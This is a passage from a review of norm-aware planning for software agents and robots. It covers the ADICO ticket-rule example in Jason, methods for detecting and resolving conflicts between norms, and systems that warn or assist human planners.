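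### The train ticket

An agent that faces the ticket rule should be able to buy a ticket, knowingly ride without one or travel another way. Winikoff and colleagues also wanted programmers to be able to build such agents in existing BDI languages without modifying the languages. None of the earlier designs they compare meets all of these requirements. N-2APL, for instance, turns an obligation into a separate goal with its own plan, but a passenger has to buy a ticket at a particular stage of a journey.

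The example agent has to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, use a ride-sharing service, drive if it has a car, or take public transport. The public transport plan is to go to the station, board the train, wait until it arrives and get off. Without any norm, the agent treats the train as free and rides without a ticket, unaware that this is wrong.

The programmer first breaks the ticket rule into parts using ADICO, a format that Crawford and Ostrom introduced in 1995 to describe the rules of human institutions. The name stands for attributes (here, being a passenger), deontic ("must"), aim (having a valid ticket), condition (riding public transport) and "or else" (a fine).

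The programmer then turns the norm into a goal, which amounts to "deal with the ticket rule", and gives the agent three plans for achieving it.

| Plan | When the agent can use it | What the agent does | Consequences listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violate | It is a paying passenger | Nothing | Expected cost of a fine, loss of reputation |
| Conform | It is a paying passenger | Buys a ticket | Price of the ticket, counted as spending for the public good |
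| Not applicable | It is not a paying passenger | Nothing | None |

Next, the programmer links the new goal to the travel plan, at a point where the agent can still comply. If the agent can buy a ticket online at any time, the link can go at the start of the public transport plan. If only the station sells tickets, the link has to come after the agent arrives there. In Jason, a single line of code can make the agent pause its journey, deal with the ticket rule and then continue. The agent thus handles the norm through the ordinary BDI cycle, in which it picks a plan for each goal.

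To make that choice, the agent compares properties of the options, such as "fast" or "medium cost", which Winikoff and colleagues call valuings. The agent's preference relation over valuings need not rank every pair, but it must not be circular or rank any valuing above itself. The agent may adopt any available plan unless it prefers another available plan to it. The consequences of the ticket rule also count as properties of the public transport plan, so the agent takes them into account when deciding how to travel.

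In the example, the agent prefers the faster option and chooses the cheaper of two equally fast options. Driving and ride-sharing are fast, public transport is medium and walking is slow. An agent that values sustainability treats public transport and walking as one step faster than they are. On the scale used for costs, a ticket is 1, the expected fine 1.5, driving 2 and ride-sharing 3. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor $a_v$, which is below 1 if the agent values spending on the public good and at least 1 otherwise.

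Suppose the agent lives too far from work to walk. If it does not value sustainability, it drives, or uses ride-sharing if it has no car. Speed settles the matter, and the ticket rule makes no difference. If it does value sustainability, public transport counts as equally fast, so the agent compares costs:

- With $a_v = 0.5$, the ticket counts as 0.5 and the fine as 1.5, so the agent buys a ticket.
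- With $a_v = 2$, the ticket counts as 2, so the agent rides without one.
- With $a_v = 1$ and a car that costs less to use than either the ticket or the expected fine, the agent drives. Without the ticket rule, it would have taken the train.

Agents switch from buying a ticket to riding without one at $a_v = 1.5$, where the ticket and the fine have equal weight. An agent with a factor of 1.2 therefore still buys a ticket, even though it places no special value on supporting public transport.

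The agent compares valuings instead of a single utility number, so it does not have to decide how much money a faster journey is worth. Instead, it always puts speed first and would pay any price for a faster journey. When it decides whether to buy the ticket, it compares two numbers, as an agent that minimises expected cost would. Loss of reputation is listed as a consequence of violating the norm, but the example's preferences cover only speed and cost. A designer could use the method to write preferences in which embarrassment outweighs a small saving.

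Winikoff and colleagues evaluate their approach with a demonstration. They implement the example in Jason and list what the agent does in six situations, including those above. They also change the rules to see how much of the program they have to rewrite. Exempting young children from the ticket rule requires only a new definition of a paying passenger. Adding a norm that passengers with cheaper tickets must carry proof of their entitlement requires a new goal with four plans, because passengers can violate the norm in two ways. It also requires small changes to the link and the definition of a passenger.

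In another variation, the agent may work from home but prefers the office on days when a norm favours meeting in person. If its attempt to get there fails and it is running late, it joins the meeting from home and violates the norm. Winikoff and colleagues have not yet tried a larger system or measured how much the extra reasoning slows an agent down. The programmer also has to work out by hand where links belong.

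### Forbidden states

A prohibition on an action fits easily into this method. If passengers must not make phone calls on the train, the programmer replaces every phone call in the affected plans with a link to a goal for that norm. The programmer then moves the call into two other plans, one for violating the norm and one for when the norm does not apply. As a result, the agent cannot make a call without first considering the norm.

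A prohibition on a state is harder to handle, because the agent has to know before it adopts a plan whether the plan will lead to that state. Most BDI systems have no way to predict this. An action in these systems is a command that the agent sends to its environment, and the agent learns the effects only afterwards. For a rule against being on a train without a ticket, Winikoff and colleagues suggest substituting a rule against boarding without one, but they acknowledge that the two are not equivalent. If a passenger's ticket expires while the train is delayed, the passenger breaks the first rule but not the second.

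N-2APL and ν-BDI avoid this difficulty by requiring information about the effects of actions. N-2APL checks whether the forbidden fact appears among the effects of any action in the plan, so it can miss forbidden combinations of facts. For example, boarding puts the agent on the train but does not cause it to lack a ticket, so the programmer would have to define "on the train without a ticket" as a separate effect. A ν-BDI agent can calculate the whole state after each step if the programmer has described every action correctly. Winikoff and colleagues considered using information about effects to find the links automatically, but doubted that the benefit would justify the work of supplying it.

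The problem is hard to avoid with norms that come from people, because people often care more about outcomes than about particular actions. When Karli forbids an agent to share her medical records, she presumably wants to keep other people from learning their contents. The agent could reveal them by emailing a list of her prescriptions, but also by putting an appointment with a kidney specialist in a calendar her colleagues can see. A programmer who replaced her prohibition with a list of forbidden actions would have to anticipate the calendar entry.

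## What a planner does when norms conflict

A planner that treats norms as hard constraints finds no plan when two of them conflict, while one that adds up penalties for violations breaks whichever norm has the smaller penalty. Researchers who wanted a more principled way to choose between conflicting norms have mostly narrowed one norm until the conflict disappears, weighted the norms, or ranked them.

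### How norms come to conflict

Two norms conflict when both apply and they give incompatible verdicts on what the agent does. Olson and colleagues classify conflicts by comparing the behaviours that the norms name:

- In a direct conflict, both norms name the same behaviour. One parent says a child may watch television after dinner, and the other says she may not.
- In an indirect conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other. A café bans animals but allows guide dogs.
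- In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours overlap but neither is a special case of the other. A museum allows visitors to take photographs and forbids them to disturb each other. Most photographs disturb nobody, and most disturbances don't involve a camera.

A program can find the conflict in the café only if it knows that a guide dog is an animal. The survey *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, calls a conflict indirect if a program needs such background knowledge to find it.

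In all these examples one of the norms is a permission, so nobody has to break a rule. The child can leave the television off. Some researchers therefore speak of a conflict only when one norm requires what another forbids, and call a clash between a permission and a prohibition an inconsistency. Others use the two words the other way round. Ignoring permissions is a poor solution for an assistant, because an agent that never told Karli's husband anything would break no rule but would not help him either.

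Two norms can also be consistent as worded and still leave no plan that satisfies both. Suppose a shop assistant must stay until the shop closes at five and must collect his son from school by a quarter past. These norms conflict only if the journey takes more than fifteen minutes, and a program could not discover this by comparing the two sentences. *Detection of Runtime Normative Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems based on Execution Scenarios* (Belchior and da Silva, 2017) deals with conflicts that depend on the order of events once a system is running. Belchior, Santos and Silva explain that a designer can supply scenarios for a program to check, or let the program generate scenarios in which the norms might conflict.

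Every detection method that Santos and colleagues surveyed compares norms two at a time. Such a method would miss the conflict if an agent had to run three one-hour errands in two hours, because any two of them fit.

Two norms can also seem to clash when some plan satisfies both. Kollingbaum and Norman allowed for this in NoA, an agent design they introduced in 2004. According to Santos and colleagues, a NoA agent examines all the plans that could fulfil an obligation. A plan is consistent if it involves no forbidden action, brings about no forbidden state and does not undo what another obligation requires. The obligation is strongly consistent if every plan is consistent, weakly consistent if at least one is, and strongly inconsistent if none is. For example, an agent that has to reach the office by nine but must not drive has a weakly consistent obligation if it can take the train. It has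 to set aside one of the norms only if driving is the only way to get there.

### Narrowing one of the norms

In *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008) remove a conflict by rewriting one norm so that it no longer covers the same cases as the other. Each norm specifies an agent, a role, an action, limits on the details of the action, and start and expiry times. A prohibition conflicts with an obligation or permission if their agents, roles and actions match, some values for the action's details satisfy both norms' limits, and both norms are in force at the same time.

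In their example, one norm obliges an agent to deploy a sensor on a grid where X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 5 and 45. Another forbids deploying it where X is between 5 and 60 and Y is between 15 and 40. The two areas overlap where X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 15 and 40. (The article gives 60 as the upper limit for X in the overlap, a slip that Santos and colleagues repeat.)

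To narrow the prohibition, the program makes one copy of it for each limit in the obligation and adds the opposite of that limit. This produces four prohibitions, for X below 10, X above 50, Y below 5 and Y above 45. The original prohibition covered only Y between 15 and 40, so the two copies that concern Y can never apply, and the program discards them. The other two forbid strips on either side of the obligation's area, and the agent may deploy the sensor anywhere the obligation covers.

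This gives up more of the prohibition than necessary. By the article's own test for compliance, a single deployment anywhere in the required area fulfils the obligation, so the agent could put the sensor at X = 20 and Y = 10, which the original prohibition did not cover. In NoA's terms, the obligation was already weakly consistent. For simplicity, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat every norm as applying to all values of its variables, although they note that an obligation normally concerns only some value.

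The program handles indirect conflicts with rules about which actions involve which others. In the main scenario, a team on an aircraft carrier must evacuate stranded aid workers from the point (40, 50). The team must not fly helicopters in bad weather or share intelligence from its drones. Evacuating people involves flying a helicopter, so in bad weather the duty to evacuate conflicts with the flight ban. The program can exempt the commander's flight to (40, 50) from the ban. Alternatively, the team can give itself permission to share information about the area with a partner on land, whose helicopters can still fly, and the program can make an exception to the ban on sharing.

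Exempting the flight makes the norms consistent, but the flight is no safer, because the weather that led to the ban has not changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the choice between flying and sharing to the team, and offer the program to show where the norms clash and how to remove each clash.

The designer also has to give the program a policy for choosing which norm to narrow, such as the older one or the one from the less powerful authority. The method therefore still relies on a ranking. If no policy covers the case, the program narrows the new norm. In Karli's case that would be the wrong one, because her earlier ban on sharing medical records would override her later permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions.

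Rewriting is also awkward to reverse. When someone withdraws a norm, the program must restore whatever that norm had narrowed, so it returns to the set of norms that existed before the withdrawn one arrived and adds all the later ones again. Rewriting can also produce a very large number of norms. In the worst case, a new norm that conflicts with $n$ others, each with $c$ limits, splits into $c^n$ pieces. With ten such norms and four limits each, it would split into more than a million. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases unlikely in practice. Olson and colleagues avoid rewriting. They store each statement as the person made it and wait until the agent needs an answer to work out whether a later statement defeats it.

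A planner can sometimes act to end a conflict between norms without changing either norm. Santos and colleagues describe a method by Şensoy and others in which the agent looks for a plan that makes one of the norms expire. For instance, if a nurse must attend an emergency but must also stay with a patient until a colleague takes over, the nurse can call a colleague. The method ranks such plans by their cost to the agent, so it needs some protection against plans that end a norm in ways the norm's author never intended. For example, an agent told to keep a surprise party secret until the guest of honour knows about it could end that norm by telling her.

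### Minimising weighted violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, leave the norms unchanged and look for the policy that violates them least. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process. Unlike the agent of Fagundes and colleagues, it does not give less weight to violations that may go unnoticed.

A norm is a pair $\langle w, \phi \rangle$, where $w$ is a positive weight and $\phi$ is a formula in linear temporal logic. The demonstration uses a robot vacuum cleaner with four norms:

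| What the norm requires at all times | Weight |
|---|---|
| All rooms are clean | 1 |
| The robot does not talk to people while they are talking | 5 |
| The robot is not damaged | 200 |
| The robot does not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

An ordinary temporal-logic planner would be little help to this robot. A single mess makes "all rooms are always clean" permanently false, after which every policy has zero chance of satisfying all the norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the agent choose, at each step, both a physical action and which norms to suspend for that step.

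To track the norms, the planner translates each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves from one internal state to another as events unfold. If the agent keeps a norm, its automaton moves on as usual. If the agent suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is and the agent incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The violation cost for one norm is

$$\textit{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w\, x_t$$

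where $x_t$ is 1 if the agent suspends the norm at step $t$ and 0 if it keeps it. The total is the sum over all norms. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is 0.99 in the demonstration, makes later violations count for less. Suspending a norm forever therefore costs $w/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times its weight.

The planner combines the states of the world with the states of all the automata in one larger Markov decision process. It looks for regions of this process where the agent can remain forever without any automaton registering a failure. For each region it finds the lowest expected violation cost by value iteration, a procedure that repeatedly updates the estimate for each state using the estimates for the states that may follow. It then runs value iteration again to find the way of reaching such a region from other states with the lowest violation cost.

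The agent does all this before it acts. Once it starts acting, it reviews its history after every step and works out which norm suspensions best account for that history. If somebody unexpectedly makes a mess, for example, the agent can treat the cleaning norm as suspended for that step and carry on.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner in four simulated scenarios with two rooms and one person. When the robot had only the cleaning norm, it cleaned as long as it could and then recharged. It let the floor get dirty for a while because if its battery had run out, it could never have cleaned again.

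In the next scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle would evaporate within three steps. The penalty for waiting was 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for the damage, so the robot waited. If the person made a mess in the other room during that time, the robot went there to clean it.

Broken glass, by contrast, does not disappear by itself. The person had a 0.125 chance of changing rooms at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step cost at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuumed the glass despite the damage.

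In the last scenario, the robot could warn the person, who might be on the phone. There was a 0.8 chance that the call would still be going on when the robot arrived, so the expected penalty for interrupting was 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor permanently added 100, for a total of 103.96. This was below 200, so the robot gave the warning and never cleaned up the glass.

The robot's choice to leave the glass is sensitive to the norm weights and the discount factor $\gamma$. If the cleaning norm had a weight of 3, leaving the floor dirty forever would carry a penalty of 300, and the robot would vacuum the glass. It would also do so with the original weights if $\gamma$ were 0.999, because permanently suspending the cleaning norm would then carry a penalty of 1,000. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced discounting to keep the total penalty finite, and they acknowledge that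 it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

The weights also imply trade-offs that few people would knowingly accept. One injury counts as much as 200 instances of damage to the robot. If the robot could not warn anyone and the person entered the room containing the glass less than once in 40,000 steps on average, the penalty for leaving the glass there forever would be less than 200. The robot would therefore protect itself and let the person eventually step on the glass.

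Kasenberg and Scheutz set the weights by hand and did not ask anyone whether the robot's choices were acceptable. They assume that the agent knows all the probabilities, and warn that the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. The number of possible combinations of kept and suspended norms at each step rises from 16 with four norms to more than a million with twenty.

An agent can also derive the weights from its own goals. In Santos and colleagues' ANA architecture, the agent adds its motivation for fulfilling one norm to its motivation for violating the other, does the same with the norms reversed, and picks the option with the larger total. The designer then doesn't have to weight every norm, but the agent favours whichever norm suits its goals.

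### Ranking the norms

Under a strict ranking, no amount of compliance with a lower norm excuses breaking a higher one. The planner compares plans on the highest norm and considers the next one only if the plans tie. Kasenberg and Scheutz begin their theoretical discussion with ranks and use weights only among norms of equal rank. The planner they built uses only weights, and they leave strict ranking to future work.

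Santos and colleagues found that most proposals for resolving conflicts rank norms. Many draw on the legal principles that a later law overrides an earlier one, a specific law overrides a general one, and a higher authority's law overrides a lower authority's. These principles can conflict, for instance when a city council passes a new general rule that clashes with an old, specific act of parliament. Şensoy and colleagues use recency only if both norms come from the same authority.

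The survey also covers work by Cholvy and Cuppens, who attached norms to roles. A Christian ought not to kill his neighbour, but a soldier ought to kill an enemy when ordered to. If a Christian soldier receives such an order, the norms of his higher-ranked role take precedence. The survey's example ranks the soldier's role first, but Cholvy and Cuppens accept that the ranking may depend on the individual, especially in moral dilemmas. The soldier's ranking has to be supplied before the logic can resolve the conflict.

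Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a more flexible kind of ranking for self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, though some pairs may be left unranked. Each rule scores every possible course of events by how badly it violates the rule. One course is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority.

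Suppose a van is blocking a car's lane. The car can squeeze past the van, close to a pedestrian, cross a solid line into the empty oncoming lane, or wait.

| Rule | Squeeze past | Cross the line | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at least 1 metre from pedestrians | 0.4 metres too close | No violation | No violation |
| Do not cross a solid line | No violation | 3 seconds across it | No violation |
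| Do not delay the passengers | No violation | No violation | 10 minutes |

If the rules rank in this order, the car waits, even if the van stays all day. With the last two rules reversed, it would cross the line to save a single second. Most drivers would instead wait for a while and then cross carefully. A designer could produce this behaviour by adding a rule against delays of more than five minutes and ranking it above the rule about the line, but someone would have to choose that limit.

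Uncertainty creates a similar difficulty. If the norm against injuring people comes first and the planner minimises the expected number of injuries, even the smallest difference in risk outweighs everything ranked below that norm. The vacuum cleaner would leave the whole house dirty forever to reduce the chance of an injury from two in a billion to one in a billion. A designer can tell the planner to ignore risks below some threshold, but then has to choose another number.

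One advantage of rulebooks is that a designer need not rank every rule at once. If the rules about the line and the delay are not ranked against each other but both rank below the rule about pedestrians, crossing the line and waiting are each better than squeezing past, and neither is better than the other. Someone can rank the two rules later without changing the preferences already settled. A regulator could, for example, set the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers.

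### Conflicts that people refuse to rank

People sometimes refuse to rank conflicting norms. Suppose a mother has promised each of her two sons that she will come to his school play, and both plays are on the same evening. If her assistant asked which promise mattered more, she might well say that neither did.

Suppose a mother has promised each of her two sons that she will come to his school, but she can't keep both promises and ranks neither above the other. A planner with weights could represent this only by giving the promises equal weight. Any small difference between the plans, such as free parking at one school, would then decide which promise to break, and she is unlikely to accept that as a reason. A rulebook represents her view better. If it leaves the two promises unranked and puts parking below both, neither plan is better than the other, however much the parking costs. But the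 planner still has no answer.

Santos and colleagues describe a design by Oren and others that draws a graph of an agent's norms and links those that conflict. One of its strategies keeps the largest set of norms that don't conflict with each other. This requires no ranking, but it gives a promise to a child the same weight as a dental appointment, so the agent would break the promise if it conflicted with two minor appointments.

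It would be better to ask the mother what she wants to do than to ask her for a general ranking. She might send her husband to one play, or ask whether one of the schools has a second performance. Later work on NoA allows for such solutions by letting the parties to a contract renegotiate conflicting norms. They can widen an obligation, cut back a prohibition or agree a temporary exception. For this to work, the agent has to notice the conflict before the evening of the plays and explain which norms are involved. Explicit norms make this easier, and Kasenberg later used them in a dialogue system that explains an agent's choices. The sons may also have views on a new arrangement, but the method of Olson and colleagues cannot weigh the norms of several people against each other.

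## Norm-aware planners built to work with people

To warn the mother about her two promises in time, an assistant would also have to predict what she was going to do. Before language models became common as planners, a few research groups built systems that could warn people about norms or discuss norms with them.

### Advising a human planner

In *Policy-driven Planning in Coalitions*, Kollingbaum, Giampapa and colleagues studied pairs of people planning a rescue mission under unfamiliar rules. One person acted for a humanitarian organisation that wanted to get wounded civilians to hospital, and the other for a military force that could provide escorts but also had its own targets to attack. Each had a written set of policies. For example, the humanitarian planner had to get a promise of an escort before sending an ambulance along a given route. Other policies limited what the partners could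 tell each other, and anything the policies didn't prohibit was allowed.

A software agent had the same policies, encoded as rules. Whenever its user composed a message or added a step to the plan, the agent intercepted the action and worked out which policies it would activate or break. Kollingbaum and colleagues compared two versions of the agent, a critic and a censor. The critic warned the user, who could withdraw the action or go ahead anyway. The censor checked only messages, and it deleted the offending parts or blocked the whole message without consulting the sender.

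The experiment had thirty pairs of paid participants, ten with the critic, ten with the censor and ten with no agent. Each pair had two hours, including the briefing and a practice problem. Without an agent, people committed seven to ten violations on average, and nobody committed fewer than three. With an agent, the median number of deliberate violations was one. However, the agents did not change the number of attempted violations by a statistically significant amount, so the improvement seems to have come from the agents intercepting violations, not from people learning the rules.

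Only 3 of the 20 people working under the censor got around it, although some tried message after message to see what would get through. But the censor could not check the plan itself, and its users produced the most expensive plans. Sixty percent of the critic's users felt they had to override it to complete their plans. These plans cost slightly more than those of unaided planners. Kollingbaum and colleagues suggest that the higher figures may be closer to the true cost of a plan, because four of the ten humanitarian planners who used the critic had broken no policy that affected the mission. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the best results. It reports in one place that only one person out of thirty treated all the wounded on the first day, with the critic's help, and in another that at least one person in each of the three conditions did.

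The agents could check only messages that people had assembled from pull-down menus. The partners could also write to each other freely in a chat window, which neither agent monitored.

### Predicting a violation

The critic could respond only after its user had chosen a step. Two members of that team, Katia Sycara and Timothy Norman, later worked on an assistant that prepares help earlier. *An Agent Architecture for Prognostic Reasoning Assistance* (Oh, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2011) describes how the assistant recognises what its user is planning, checks the predicted plan against the norms and then makes its own plan to help.

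Oh and colleagues explain the method in *Prognostic normative reasoning in coalition planning* (2011), with the example of an aid organisation that needs an armed escort on certain routes through a conflict area. The assistant represents the user's situation as a Markov decision process and assumes that she generally chooses actions that serve her goal, but it doesn't know what the goal is. For each possible goal $g$, it calculates a policy $\pi_g(s,a)$, the probability that someone pursuing $g$ would take action $a$ in state $s$. After observing a series $O_t$ of states and actions, it updates the probability of each goal using Bayes' rule. The chances of moving from one state to another do not depend on the goal, so they cancel out, which leaves

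$$p(g \mid O_t) \;\propto\; p(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi_g(s_i,a_i)$$

The assistant scales these values so that they add up to 1. Suppose two villages are equally likely destinations at first, and the user then takes two turnings. Someone going to the first village would take them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and someone going to the second with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.72 and 0.06, so the probability that she is going to the first village rises from 0.5 to 0.72/0.78, or about 0.92.

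The assistant then simulates what she may do next and builds a plan-tree with the probability of each state she may reach. In the published example, she will next be in area 16 with probability 0.8 or area 15 with probability 0.17. An intelligence message lists areas 3, 16 and 21 as unsafe, and a norm requires an escort in all of them. Nobody has arranged one, so the assistant predicts a violation in area 16.

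To prevent it, the assistant tries different values for the facts it can influence and looks for a state that complies with every norm while differing from the predicted one in as few facts as possible. A state in which the escort request has succeeded complies fully. One in which the assistant has alerted the user complies partially, because a further norm requires an alert when she is about to enter a conflict area without an escort. Logicians call this further norm a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a norm about what to do when someone breaks another norm. The assistant adopts both states as goals, ranks the first higher, and plans how to reach one of them. The user's plan stays as it is unless she changes it, and the assistant can, for example, request an escort while she works on the rest of the mission.

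To keep the plan-tree small, the assistant discards states whose probability falls below a threshold, regardless of how serious a violation in those states would be. With a threshold of 0.2, it would ignore a 17% chance that she was about to drive into a minefield.

Oh and colleagues report no experiment in that paper, but in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Intelligent Information Agents*, Oh, Meneguzzi and Sycara (2011) tried much the same prediction method on people, without any norms. Seven players had five minutes per game to get through a maze in which every door needed a code. The agent could observe only the colour of the player's current room. It predicted the player's route and fetched the codes in advance. Players reached the goal in six games, all with the agent's help. With its help, the average time spent looking for codes fell from 48.1 to 10.7 seconds. The players completed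 only 13 games, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to draw a statistical conclusion.

The experiment supports the prediction of what people will need, but doesn't show whether a warning about a norm arrives in time or whether anyone heeds it. In a follow-up, *A cognitive architecture for emergency response*, Meneguzzi, Oh and colleagues (2012) noted that researchers had rarely combined plan recognition, workload estimates and assistance in one system and evaluated the whole system.

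Others have since worked on parts of the problem. The agent in *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts*, by Hübner, Yan and colleagues, simulates the future before it commits to a goal, but it checks its own plans for norm violations, not a person's. Shen, Hu and Zhang write in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* that the step from recognising someone's goal to deciding when and how to help is still underexplored.

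### Institutions for robots and people

A robot in someone's home also has to predict what people will do. *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner* (Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti) describes a robot that considers several hypotheses about a person's plan and avoids situations the person would not want. For instance, if it expected someone to have breakfast in the kitchen, it could clean another room first. *Too Cool for School* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2014) extends this approach to social norms. Its planner recognises the social situation from what people are doing and treats the norms for that situation as constraints on the robot's plan.

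These norms referred to particular activities of particular robots and people. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) groups norms into institutions so that a designer can write them once and use them elsewhere. An institution consists of roles, actions, objects and the norms that connect them. Football, for example, has goalkeepers, attacking, a ball, and a norm that a goalkeeper must defend the goal. To apply an institution in a particular place, somebody provides a *grounding*, which specifies what counts as what. If some children play in a meadow, the meadow counts as the pitch, two trees as the goalposts, and Tom as the goalkeeper. With a different grounding, the same institution can regulate a match between robots.

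A program first checks that every participant can do what its role requires and that each role has the right number of participants. It can then check whether a course of events complies with the norms. In a trading example, a robot hands cash to a person called Sally and receives a battery, which satisfies all the norms. In a second version, Sally hands cash back instead, which breaks a norm because cash counts as payment in the grounding but not as goods.

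When the robot has to plan, Tomic and colleagues use regimentation. They translate the norms into constraints and give them to an existing planner, which looks for a plan that satisfies them all.

They demonstrated the system with a children's game. A runner has to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word beginning with each one before moving on, while a catcher chases the runner. The catcher was a robot that could only follow a tag reader, which was fitted either underneath another robot or in a special shoe. Two robots played first. To let a child take over as runner, the designers changed the grounding and kept the norms the same.

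The norms require less than the game does. By the published definition, an agent fulfils an obligation if it performs the required action at least once, whatever the object of the action. A runner who goes to one letter and says one suitable word has met every obligation, although Tomic and colleagues say that the norm covers each letter. The catcher fulfils its duty to catch the runner as soon as it starts following, because following counts as catching in the grounding.

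Tomic and colleagues include a picture of the robot and the child playing, but they took no measurements. The two-robot game was easier in one respect, because the system could send each robot its part of the plan, whereas it cannot correct a child's plan when the child skips a letter or wanders off. Tomic and colleagues leave for later work cases where several institutions apply at once, as when children play a game at school and must still follow the school's rules.

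### Questioning and changing an agent's norms

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that lets a person discuss an agent's norms with it and change them. Like Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner, the agent makes plans that violate its norms as little as possible. In the demonstration, the agent is a robot in a store that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. One norm requires it to leave the store holding both. A more important norm forbids it to leave with anything it has not bought, and it can afford only one item.

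The robot buys the glasses. When its user asks why it did not bring everything, it replies that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. She asks how, and it says it would have picked up both items, paid for the watch and left. This would have broken the rule against leaving with glasses it had not bought. When she asks why that would have been worse, it answers that taking the glasses without paying is worse than leaving without the watch. This last answer repeats the ranking without giving a reason for it. To answer such questions, the agent constructs the alternative the user has in mind and compares the violations in that alternative with its own.

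The user can add norms with phrases such as "you must" and "you can't", and remove them with phrases such as "you don't have to" and "you may". She can also say "suppose" to try out a change, then "make it so" if she likes the result and wants the robot to adopt it. If she asks the robot to suppose that it did not have to bring everything, it replies that it would have left the store without breaking any rules. The shopping order was its only reason to buy anything, so norms motivate this agent, whereas in SocialBot they only prevent disclosures.

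In this system, each norm has to state that something is always or eventually the case, and each fact in the norm can concern at most one object. "Share my prescriptions with my husband" involves both the prescriptions and the husband, so Karli could not express it unless a programmer invented a single term for the whole idea. Saying "you may" deletes a prohibition, which the user has to specify exactly. Karli could use it to lift her whole ban on sharing medical records, but not to make an exception for her husband.

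A new norm also takes priority over all the older ones. This would suit Karli, who expects her later statements to prevail. But if the robot's user had added the shopping order after the ban on stealing, the robot would have bought one item and stolen the other. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the agent could show the user what it would do if a new norm had different priorities, and ask which she prefers. They also suggest letting only trusted users remove norms, and perhaps making some moral norms permanent.

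They do not report testing the dialogue system with users. For a companion paper, *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (2019), they asked people to compare the agent's explanations with those of alternative versions. People rated how intelligible the explanations were, how well they helped them understand the agent, and how much they trusted it. That study came before the features for adding and removing norms, so it does not show whether people can use those features successfully.

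### Moving around people

Robots that share a corridor or a shop with people also need norms, which their designers often express as penalties. A path planner normally looks for a short route without obstacles. To make it keep a polite distance, the designer can add a penalty for passing close to someone. Suppose the direct route is 10 metres long but passes right beside a person, and a detour is 12 metres long. If passing that close counts as 5 extra metres, the direct route counts as 15 metres and the robot takes the detour. Like other penalties, this one can be outweighed, and the robot would pass right beside the person if the detour were longer than 15 metres.

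People expect robots to do more than keep their distance. According to *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024), most research on social navigation has concerned obstacle-free paths that respect personal distance, but some norms, such as going to the end of a queue, have little to do with movement. A gap between two people in a queue may be wide enough for a robot, but stepping into it would be pushing in. The paper's method recognises common social situations and adjusts the planner's costs to match, so the same gap can be free space in one situation and off limits in another.

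*Knowledge-based Reasoning for Navigation* describes a museum robot that balances reaching its destination quickly against objectives such as not getting too close to visitors. To find out what else matters in a museum, the robot's designers interviewed visitors, volunteers and staff and began turning the answers into social rules. The work was still in progress, but it drew norms from people in the museum rather than from the designers alone.

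### How much the tests covered

| System | Norms in the example | Who supplied them | People in the test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic and censor, Kollingbaum and colleagues | A written set of policies for each planner | The designers | 60, in pairs | Violations, plan cost and treatment of the wounded |
| Predictive assistant, Oh and colleagues | An escort rule and a duty to alert the user | The designers | None with norms; 7 in the maze | Time and progress in the maze |
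| Letter game, Tomic and colleagues | Five norms and a limit of one player per role | The designers | One child, in a demonstration | Nothing |
| Shopping robot, Kasenberg and colleagues | Two norms, plus any the user adds | The designers, then the user in set phrases | Judges of the explanations only | Ratings of the explanations |

All four systems worked with only a few norms, already in a form the program could process. Apart from the study by Kollingbaum and colleagues, the tests were too small or too limited to show whether norm-aware planning helped anyone. Even in that study, the researchers gave participants their policies in the briefing, and no participant contributed a norm of their own.

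## Why most of the research stayed among artificial agents

Systems such as the critic for mission planners and the shopping robot that takes new rules from its user disprove the claim that researchers have explored norm-guided planning "only within communities of artificial agents". But these few counterexamples do not settle the more serious criticism, that researchers have mostly neglected human-AI settings.

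### How far the claim holds

Olson and colleagues give no count to support the claim, so it rests on their own reading of the literature. They name one earlier norm-guided planner in their discussion of related work, Kollingbaum and Norman's NoA, and they don't cite the critic or the shopping robot, which both count against the claim.

The closest thing to a count of this research is a review of how agents identify norms, not how they plan with them. In *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for papers published since 2009, collected 80 and kept 35. Six of these reported no experimental results. Thirteen used toy examples, meaning small worlds with few possible states and actions and no real-world data, and sixteen used richer environments. These categories don't show whether people took part, since even a rich environment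 may contain none. Some of the 35 papers studied human norms without human participants. For example, one tool extracted norms from programmers' bug reports, and another project looked for norms in records of events between countries.

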